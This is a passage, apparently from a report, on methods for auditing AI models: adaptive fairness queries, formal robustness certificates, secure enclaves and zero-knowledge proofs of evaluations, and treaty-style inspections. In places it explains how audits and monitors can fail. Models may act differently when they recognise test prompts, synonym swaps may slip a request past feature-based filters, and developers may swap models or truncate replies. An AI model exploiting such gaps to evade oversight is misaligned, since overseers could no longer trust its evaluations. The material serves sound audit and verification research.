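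If a type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor's choice of questions makes no difference. Only the share of each group that she has asked about matters. The fairness gap can still vary by as much as 2 minus the sum of those two shares, where 2 is the distance from one extreme (every member of one group favoured and none of the other) to its opposite. Asking about 10 per cent of each group reduces the possible variation from 2 to 1.8, whether she chooses people at random or with the best adaptive strategy. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and remain accurate elsewhere, as many large modern models can.

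For less flexible models, the choice of questions can matter. One example is a toy model that memorises a limited number of answers and says no to everything else. With 100 questions and a population of 1,000, the best possible selection of questions beats a random one when the model can memorise only a small share of the population, but the advantage disappears once it can memorise more than about 70 per cent. The researchers also trained four common types of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with 500 different settings in all, and audited each on a random 10 per cent of the data. More flexible models left more room for manipulation, and on two of the three datasets the most flexible models came close to the maximum.

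This impossibility result holds for the same reason as Srivastava's. In both, the system's answer to one question gives the auditor no information about its answer to another, so she can't use earlier answers to choose better questions. The guarantee that Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues ask for is also very demanding, because it has to hold against every replacement model the company could make. If the model stays the same, even a random sample measures its fairness gap with ordinary statistical accuracy, and a well-chosen sample may do so with fewer questions.

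*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an auditor can reduce the number of queries by choosing them based on earlier results. It measures the difference in AUROC between two groups, which shows, for example, whether a system that scores comments for toxicity separates toxic from harmless comments better for one group than for the other. The method uses two small language models that roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest difference between the groups that is consistent with those scores and the other with the smallest. The auditor queries the examples on which the two models disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats until their estimates of the difference are close.

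| System audited | Permitted error | Queries with active selection | Queries with a sample balanced across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

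The figures are averages over 20 runs. Those for the balanced sample varied widely, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1,300 to 7,700 queries in the first row. The savings are largest when the auditor wants high precision and the bias is severe. On GPT-4.1-mini, active selection did worse than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the small models were a poor match for GPT-4.1-mini. There, the range between the two models' estimates also contained the true value less often, so Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a working guide rather than a guarantee. Repeatedly retraining the small models also takes considerable computing time, which offsets some of the saving for an auditor with little money.

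In this method the auditor adapts her queries to answer a closed question. She chooses the measure and the two groups before she starts, and she needs a pool of examples whose right answers she already knows, along with each person's group. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish their aim of measuring a chosen quantity from the red-teamer's aim of finding as many failures as possible. An auditor who uses their method to compare men with women will get a precise figure for that gap, but she will not learn from it that the system also marks down people who went to a particular school.

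## Formal certificates: proving a stated property of a model

A formal certificate proves that a model meets a written condition on every input in a defined set, even an infinite one, such as all the slightly altered versions of one photograph. Random testing can only bound how often the model fails.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a failure that a standard attack missed and an exhaustive search found. They let every pixel in a picture of a handwritten eight change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The attack used the network's gradients to search for a misclassified picture, taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, but the network classified the worst picture the attack found as an eight. The exhaustive search then found a permitted picture that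 the network classified as a two. The attack was adaptive and had white-box access, so open-ended access alone did not guarantee that an auditor would find the failure.

### Carrying a range through a network

The simplest way to prove such a condition is interval bound propagation, which runs a range of values through the network in place of a single input. Take a tiny network that decides from two sensor readings, a and b, whether to apply a brake. It has two neurons, and each replaces a negative result with zero:

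first neuron = 2a − b

second neuron = a + b − 1.5

score = first neuron − 3 × second neuron

The brake goes on if the score is above zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the neurons give 1.5 and 0, so the score is 1.5. The auditor wants to prove that the brake also goes on if each reading is off by up to 0.1.

Reading a then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, at 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The second is highest when both readings are highest, at 1.1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.2. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the brake goes on for every pair of readings in the range. For a large network, calculating bounds this way takes about as much computing as running the network twice.

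If the readings can be off by 0.2, the same method fails. The first neuron can be as low as 0.9 and the second as high as 0.4, which gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The true minimum is 0.5, so the brake would still always go on. The bound is too low because it combines a value of the first neuron that requires a = 0.8 with a value of the second that requires a = 1.2. Interval bounds often fail to certify true conditions in this way, although they never certify a false one.

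The auditor can still complete the proof by splitting the range. For a between 0.8 and 1.0, the lower bound is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. For a between 1.0 and 1.2, it is 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. Both bounds are above zero, which proves the condition for the whole range. The best current verifiers split ranges this way, with tighter bounds than plain intervals give, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

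### Certifying a vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the network's internals altogether. They add random noise to a picture many times, ask the classifier to label each noisy copy, and return the most common label. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. If the top label wins a share pA of the votes and no other label wins more than pB, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change until the picture has moved by at least

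R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. On the usual 255-level scale, a radius of 0.64 allows one pixel to change by 163 levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by about five levels each.

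The proof works because moving the picture a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the top label's share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the picture has moved by 0.64.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the auditor estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, she can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for the same noise. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

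The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if a company releases the original to save computing time. Smoothing lowers accuracy too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that labelled 67 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent respectively. However, the method works on a network of any size, and an auditor with black-box access can carry it out.

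### How far verification reaches

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These examples show the range of problems:

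| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable throughout a region of positions and speeds |
| Classifier of sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | A sentence and a box of numbers around its paraphrases all get the same label |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states |
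| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 |

The 94 per cent success rate applies to the benchmarks used, not to networks in general. The teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and they proposed many of them. The largest parameter counts are also misleading, because some networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two to five inputs that can vary. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear mostly in very small versions.

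Progress has been slow on one standard problem, which is to train a classifier of small colour pictures that keeps the right label when every pixel changes by up to 8/255. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues could verify this for about 32 per cent of test pictures. The best network in a 2026 competition benchmark reaches 35.5 per cent, and the benchmark's proposer trained it with state-of-the-art methods.

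Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result close to the boundary can differ between the proof and the running system. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

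### Certificates for language models

The sentence classifier in the competition shows how narrow a proof about language can be. Its tasks include detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input. The box is the smallest that contains the paraphrases the researchers generated, so another rewording could fall outside it.

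In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) work with full language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, but prove much less about them. Their program takes a single prompt and explores the possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. It keeps separate totals for the probability of finished replies that pass a fixed check and those that fail. Suppose passing replies account for 62 per cent of the probability so far, failing ones for 15 per cent, and unexplored ones for the other 23. The chance of an acceptable reply must then be between 62 and 85 per cent. If the required chance is 90 per cent, the program can certify the prompt as risky without exploring further.

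The tests covered leaks of email addresses, insecure code and toxic text in five models, with 300 prompts for each task. Each prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks. On toxicity, the program certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling method did on the same budget. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the sampling method could count only the exact probability of each distinct reply it had drawn. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic replies had a combined probability of at least 68 per cent on average. Twenty ordinary samples would usually have shown with high confidence, though not certainty, that such a prompt was risky.

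The program can also certify safety, as it did for 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts with the model Qwen3-4B. But replies could be at most 16 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the computation needed grows quickly with length. The auditor also needs grey-box access to see the model's next-word probabilities. Another AI model scored the replies for toxicity. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee covers only what the chosen check detects.

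A statistical certificate extends the claim from one prompt to many. Someone first defines a distribution of prompts, such as requests combined at random with jailbreaks (instructions meant to defeat a model's safeguards). An auditor then computes an ordinary sampling bound for that distribution, as *Lumos* (2025) describes. Wadhwa and colleagues combined this kind of bound with their proofs for single prompts and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their email-leak distribution were risky for every model.

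Such a certificate applies only to the distribution it was calculated for. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that grade other models' answers, requires a new calculation whenever the prompts, the answering model or its sampling settings change. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns against relying too much on statistical certificates where the stakes are high, and notes that they inherit any bias in the human labels they are based on.

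Researchers have also adapted smoothing to language, but it takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a defence still detects a harmful prompt after an attacker changes some of its words or adds a suffix. Certifying 50 prompts took a million samples for each prompt and about two weeks on eight high-end processors. The 99 per cent confidence applies to each certificate separately, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate among the 50 could be as high as 39 per cent.

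### Proofs built from interpretability

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove a property of it with far less calculation than a verifier that has to allow for every way the numbers might combine. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They turned explanations of how the models do this into proofs of a minimum accuracy, with a worst-case allowance for whatever the explanation left out. Better explanations gave shorter proofs, but the allowances compounded, which is a serious obstacle to using the method on models with many layers.

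Later work covers larger models by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds parts of vision models that provably behave like the whole model over a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines two components of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. Under a tiny disturbance to the model's numerical representation of the text, one component provably kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only one. At four times that disturbance, neither certificate held for any sentence. Even the larger disturbance was only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificates covered no actual sentence other than the test sentences themselves.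 The calculation for the whole model also relied on a sampled estimate of its error, multiplied by a safety factor, so it is not a complete proof.

These methods could at least test the tools that white-box auditors rely on. Auditors often read a model's internals through a simpler stand-in network with features labelled in plain terms. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give an example in which swapping in a synonym changes the main features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. An auditor who blocked requests based on these features would let the reworded request through. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 and cut the proved limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Even then, their guarantee that a feature would survive such rewording covered only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Some of this instability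 comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21 per cent of single-synonym swaps. Verifiers still can't handle the full model, so the proofs cover one layer at a time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs to play a much larger part. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they would require developers to demonstrate safety to the standard society expects of critical infrastructure. Their approach needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that world model.

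The competition's drone controller is a small example of this approach. The world model is a small neural network that imitates the drone's motion, the specification is stability, and the verifier proves stability for every state in a region. The proof no longer applies if the real drone meets a gust of wind that the network doesn't model.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two parts for a general-purpose AI. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The specification is just as difficult, because a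 proof that an AI will not cause harm needs a definition of harm that a computer can apply to any outcome. The toxicity check above shows how crude the available substitutes are.

Supporters reply that a world model need not be complete, since it can allow for a wide range of possibilities where knowledge is poor. A proof that covers the whole range holds in reality if the truth lies within it. They add that a specification can be narrower than "no harm", such as a limit on the voltage in a power grid. These arguments are convincing for machines with few inputs and well-understood physics. They help much less with a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. If the world model allowed for everything a reader might do, almost no useful answer could be proved safe.

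Another reply is that AI will do the mathematical work, and by 2026 this had partly come true. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition, took two months to build with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write the Lean proofs behind their method. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

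AI has made verifiers and proofs much easier to produce, but it has not yet produced certificates for the models that auditors most want to check. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes proofs from interpretability as still confined to small models. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem's definition of "safe" is the right one. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

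### Which failures a certificate excludes

A certificate can prove that a model does not fall short on a known measure for any input in a stated set, provided that someone has written the measure as a formal condition. It can also rule out a failure caused by a rare trigger within that set, which is its greatest advantage over testing. An auditor who samples inputs can easily miss such a trigger, whereas a proof covers every input in the set. Even if a developer has hidden the trigger cryptographically, a sound verifier will at worst run out of time, and will not certify a false condition. The proof does not extend to triggers outside the set, so a proof about changes of 1/255 in each pixel does not cover a sticker on a road sign.

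A proof from the weights also covers behaviour that changes under test, because it applies to every input in the set, whether or not the model would treat that input as a test. A statistical certificate lacks this protection, because the auditor runs the model on sample prompts, which the model may be able to distinguish from real ones.

A certificate can rule out particular outputs, but not a hidden or deceptive aim behind them. It also cannot rule out hidden capabilities. A model proven never to give certain instructions may still have the knowledge to do so, and the proof does not apply to the new weights that fine-tuning produces. A company could also certify one model and serve another. A zero-knowledge proof can show which computation the company ran, but not that the model is safe. A certificate does not cover failures in the developer's own processes, because these occur outside the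 model.

A formal certificate does not rule out failures that nobody thought to ask about. A chatbot could be proven to give the right painkiller dose for every possible wording of the question and still promote one brand. The verifier checks every input in the set, but only against conditions that a person has thought to specify.

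## Demonstrations: proving that a fixed test was run on the right model

Formal certificates do not yet exist for the large models that most people use, so overseers rely mainly on test scores. A score means little if the developer saw the questions in advance, or if users get a different model from the one tested. Suppose an auditor has written 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous help and wants to know how many of them a company's chatbot will answer. If she sends them through the company's API, the company receives them in plain text, and they could end up in the training data for its next model. If she asks for a copy of the model instead, the company has to hand over weights that were very expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. Even if they solve this problem, users have only the company's word that they are talking to the model she tested.

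Auditors and companies have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says these have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But such contracts and promises require the auditor to trust the company, and prompts can still leak into training data by accident, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

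### Two secrets in one machine

A secure enclave can hold the auditor's prompts and the company's weights without showing either side the other's secret. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Anyone who inspects the memory, including the computer's owner, finds only scrambled data.

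As the enclave's software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that layer changes. It then signs the list of hashes. This signed list is the attestation, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that it came from a genuine chip. The auditor can't learn what the software does from the hashes alone. But if the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, she can compile it herself and compare the hashes. She sends her prompts only if they match.

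This protects one user from the owner of the computer, but an audit has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the solution with a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation before sending their balances. In an audit, the weights and the prompts take the place of the balances.

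Audits are harder because the code may be secret too. The company's program for running its model may contain trade secrets, but the auditor needs to know that the program will not copy her prompts out of the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Functions that add or multiply arrays of numbers can go on the list because they cannot send anything out.

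### Linking a score to later answers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers the whole path from the test to the user:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the company compresses it inside another enclave, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
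3. A fresh enclave starts and publishes its attestation. The company checks this and uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor does the same with her test.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When a user later sends a prompt, it goes to an enclave that refuses to run any model whose hash does not match the log. The user gets the reply with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

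The last step prevents a different model from being substituted. It also lets a user who receives a harmful reply show a regulator that the reply came from a model that had passed the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of evidence in court to show which model was driving.

Their prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models. The researchers gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware. The GPU ran the model at its full 16-bit precision.

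| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In the paper's table, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give that last ratio as 21.7. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Nvidia reports a loss of less than 5 per cent for the enclave mode of its H100 GPU, a figure cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues.

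Compression is a more serious weakness than cost. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the full one. The signed statement from step 2 proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. A company that has the compressed model audited and then serves the full one is openly substituting one model for another.

A valid signature also does not make a score precise. The compressed model gave toxic replies to 2.4 per cent of prompts in the enclave, and to 2.0 and 1.7 per cent in two runs outside it. The researchers attributed the differences to random variation in the model's answers. On 500 prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is three or four replies. An enclave would have signed any of these results. A company that can repeat the test could publish only its best run, unless the public log shows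 every attempt.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial between two organisations, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used only public materials. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

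In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test to use both a proprietary model and private prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google had not released for others to download. One evaluator, the non-profit AI auditing institute AVERI, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

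Both tests ran on an H100 enclave in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. In AVERI's run, only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies, as MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also reports.

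The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues doesn't give scores, the number of prompts or the cost, so it provides evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety. Human work was again the main obstacle, with legal agreements and code review taking more effort than the computing.

The report describes gaps in the protection. Some of the code that runs Gemini uses Google's own methods, and rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not have all the code inspected or checked against the agreed list, and accepted the arrangement knowing this. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation.

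Google thus owned the model, the cloud and part of the system that was supposed to protect AVERI from Google. The pilot still made an accidental leak much less likely, because the prompts never passed through an ordinary API, but it gave weaker protection against a company determined to read them. It also left out the last step of Attestable Audits, so users of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still have to trust that Google is giving them the model AVERI tested.

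### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that reveal secrets through changes in encrypted memory, interrupt the processor at chosen moments, or make it treat one piece of memory as two. Such attacks can expose prompts, and an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can also sign false attestations.

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw with new software or firmware, the attestation shows which version a machine is running, so auditors can reject machines that haven't been updated. Physical attacks are harder to deal with. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on the H100 enclave excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it protects against. That exclusion is reasonable when a bank rents a computer from a cloud company with no interest in its data. In an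 audit, however, the developer may own the data centre, and it has a motive to read the prompts.

The two sides could instead use a machine owned by a third party, which the 2024 design allowed. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and the test, and an attacker needs to break only one to steal both.

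### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use them to prove evaluation results for many types of model. The company first publishes a hash of its weights. It then converts the model's calculation into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is correct. For each test question, it publishes the answer and a proof that it knows secret weights that match the hash and satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. If a user later doubts a reply, the company can prove that the same weights produced it.

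Checking millions of equations one by one would be slow, and would reveal the weights. Proof systems instead check a random combination of them. Suppose there are three equations, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the differences between their left and right sides, which should all be zero. Once the company has committed itself to all the numbers in its calculation, the checker picks a random number r and asks whether

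e₁ + e₂ × r + e₃ × r² = 0.

If any of the three differences is not zero, at most two values of r can make the sum zero. Since r is chosen from a trillion trillion values, a company with a false equation has almost no chance of passing, even when there are millions of equations. Further cryptography lets the checker confirm the sum without seeing the numbers. In practice, the software derives r from a hash of what the company has committed to, so nobody has to pick it in person.

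In 2024 this was far too slow for real language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to produce one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Each token of a reply needs its own proof, so a benchmark of 500 questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days on the same machine. Checking each proof took less than three seconds.

Two years later, companies can produce proofs for models of a useful size. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company prove that a reply came from a particular model. Anthropic released it as open source, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves whole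 replies, including the model's random choices between possible next words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to save work by checking only a random sample of the calculation.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
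| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for a sample of the calculation | Intended, but not fully proved for this version |

At Sable's speed, one GPU could prove 500 test replies, each 4,096 tokens including the prompt, in about 13 hours for roughly $32. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs an observer could reconstruct a secret model, so Solberg intends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely next word. It can check every token of a stored reply by a looser rule, but it would also accept a reply that the company had cut short, for example just before the dangerous part in a safety test.

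FlashProve and Sable also prove nothing about the model a company normally serves. Language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact results, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next word as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama disagrees with the 16-bit original on 6.8 per cent of words in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The proof therefore rules out substitution only if the company also serves users the whole-number version. Some companies might accept doing so, since Solberg's version, tested on other models, loses less than two percentage points on standard benchmarks.

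Song avoids the replacement by checking samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation, or swap just under half of the words in every reply, and still pass. Those settings might catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not one that edits a few dangerous sentences. Tightening both limits from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as long.

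Many modern products also search the web or run programs between calls to the model, and a dishonest company could invent the results. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models cover only the model's calculation.

With a zero-knowledge proof of this kind, the company still sees every question, because it runs the model itself to produce the proof. An enclave can keep the questions secret, but it requires trust in the hardware, which a proof does not. An auditor who worries mainly about leaked questions needs the enclave. Proofs are better for a public that worries mainly about being served a cheaper model, because anyone can check them years later without special equipment.

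### Asking the owner's permission

Outside researchers can also choose their own questions and ask the owner to approve each one. OpenMined's software PySyft, which both pilots used, works much like the "flexible query API" of Casper and colleagues, in which auditors write their tests against mock versions. The researcher submits each program with rules for how it may use the real data and who may see the result. The owner reads the code and accepts or refuses it. If there are two owners, both must agree. In the pilots, an enclave then enforced the agreement.

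Having to approve the auditor's code gives a company some control over the audit, because it can refuse without giving a reason. Reading the code also shows the company what the auditor suspects. Approval takes time too. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, an auditor who asked 250 questions, choosing each after seeing the last answer, would need nearly 117 hours.

An auditor can avoid most of this delay by writing a program that chooses its own questions. The method of Hartmann and colleagues, which picks each query where two small models disagree most, could run inside an enclave after a single approval. The owner would approve a strategy rather than a list of prompts. The audit would then be adaptive, but only in ways the auditor had planned in advance.

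### Inspections under a treaty

States have a similar problem when they check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Proposals for AI treaties often draw on nuclear arms control. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing how the weapon was built. Detectors would measure the radiation, and a computer would compare the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. An "information barrier" would hide the readings, so inspectors would see only a green or red light. The owner had to be sure that the equipment revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged the light. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has put them into use.

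Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable system for AI in 2023. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Inspectors could later collect the snapshots from a sample of chips and require the owner to show which training run each one came from. They would learn whether the run had stayed within the agreed limits without taking the model away. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues count the proposal among the seminal works on combining transparency with secrecy.

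Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But these proofs cover a model's replies, and a limit on training would need proofs about training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting on verifying AI without unrestricted access, where researchers discussed other methods, including analogue sensors and repeating parts of a calculation.

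Nuclear inspections also show that agreed measurements can be accurate and still miss a weapons programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting. Their earlier measurements had covered only what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared.

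### What nobody can notice

Enclaves and proofs can show that a test ran on a particular model, and enclaves can also keep the test from leaking. Neither improves the questions, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of an evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Secrecy can make bad questions harder to detect, because outsiders cannot read the prompts and point out what is missing, as they can with a public benchmark. They have to trust the auditor's choice. AILuminate reduces this problem by publishing its hazard categories, but it keeps some of its prompts secret, and readers cannot judge whether those prompts are any good.

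How much people can discover after an audit depends on what is released. South and colleagues say a company can either publish the proof of every answer or prove only the total score. They give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. Outsiders can find this difference later only if the company publishes every answer. Companies have a reason to publish only the total, because a competitor could use the individual answers to train an imitation of the model.

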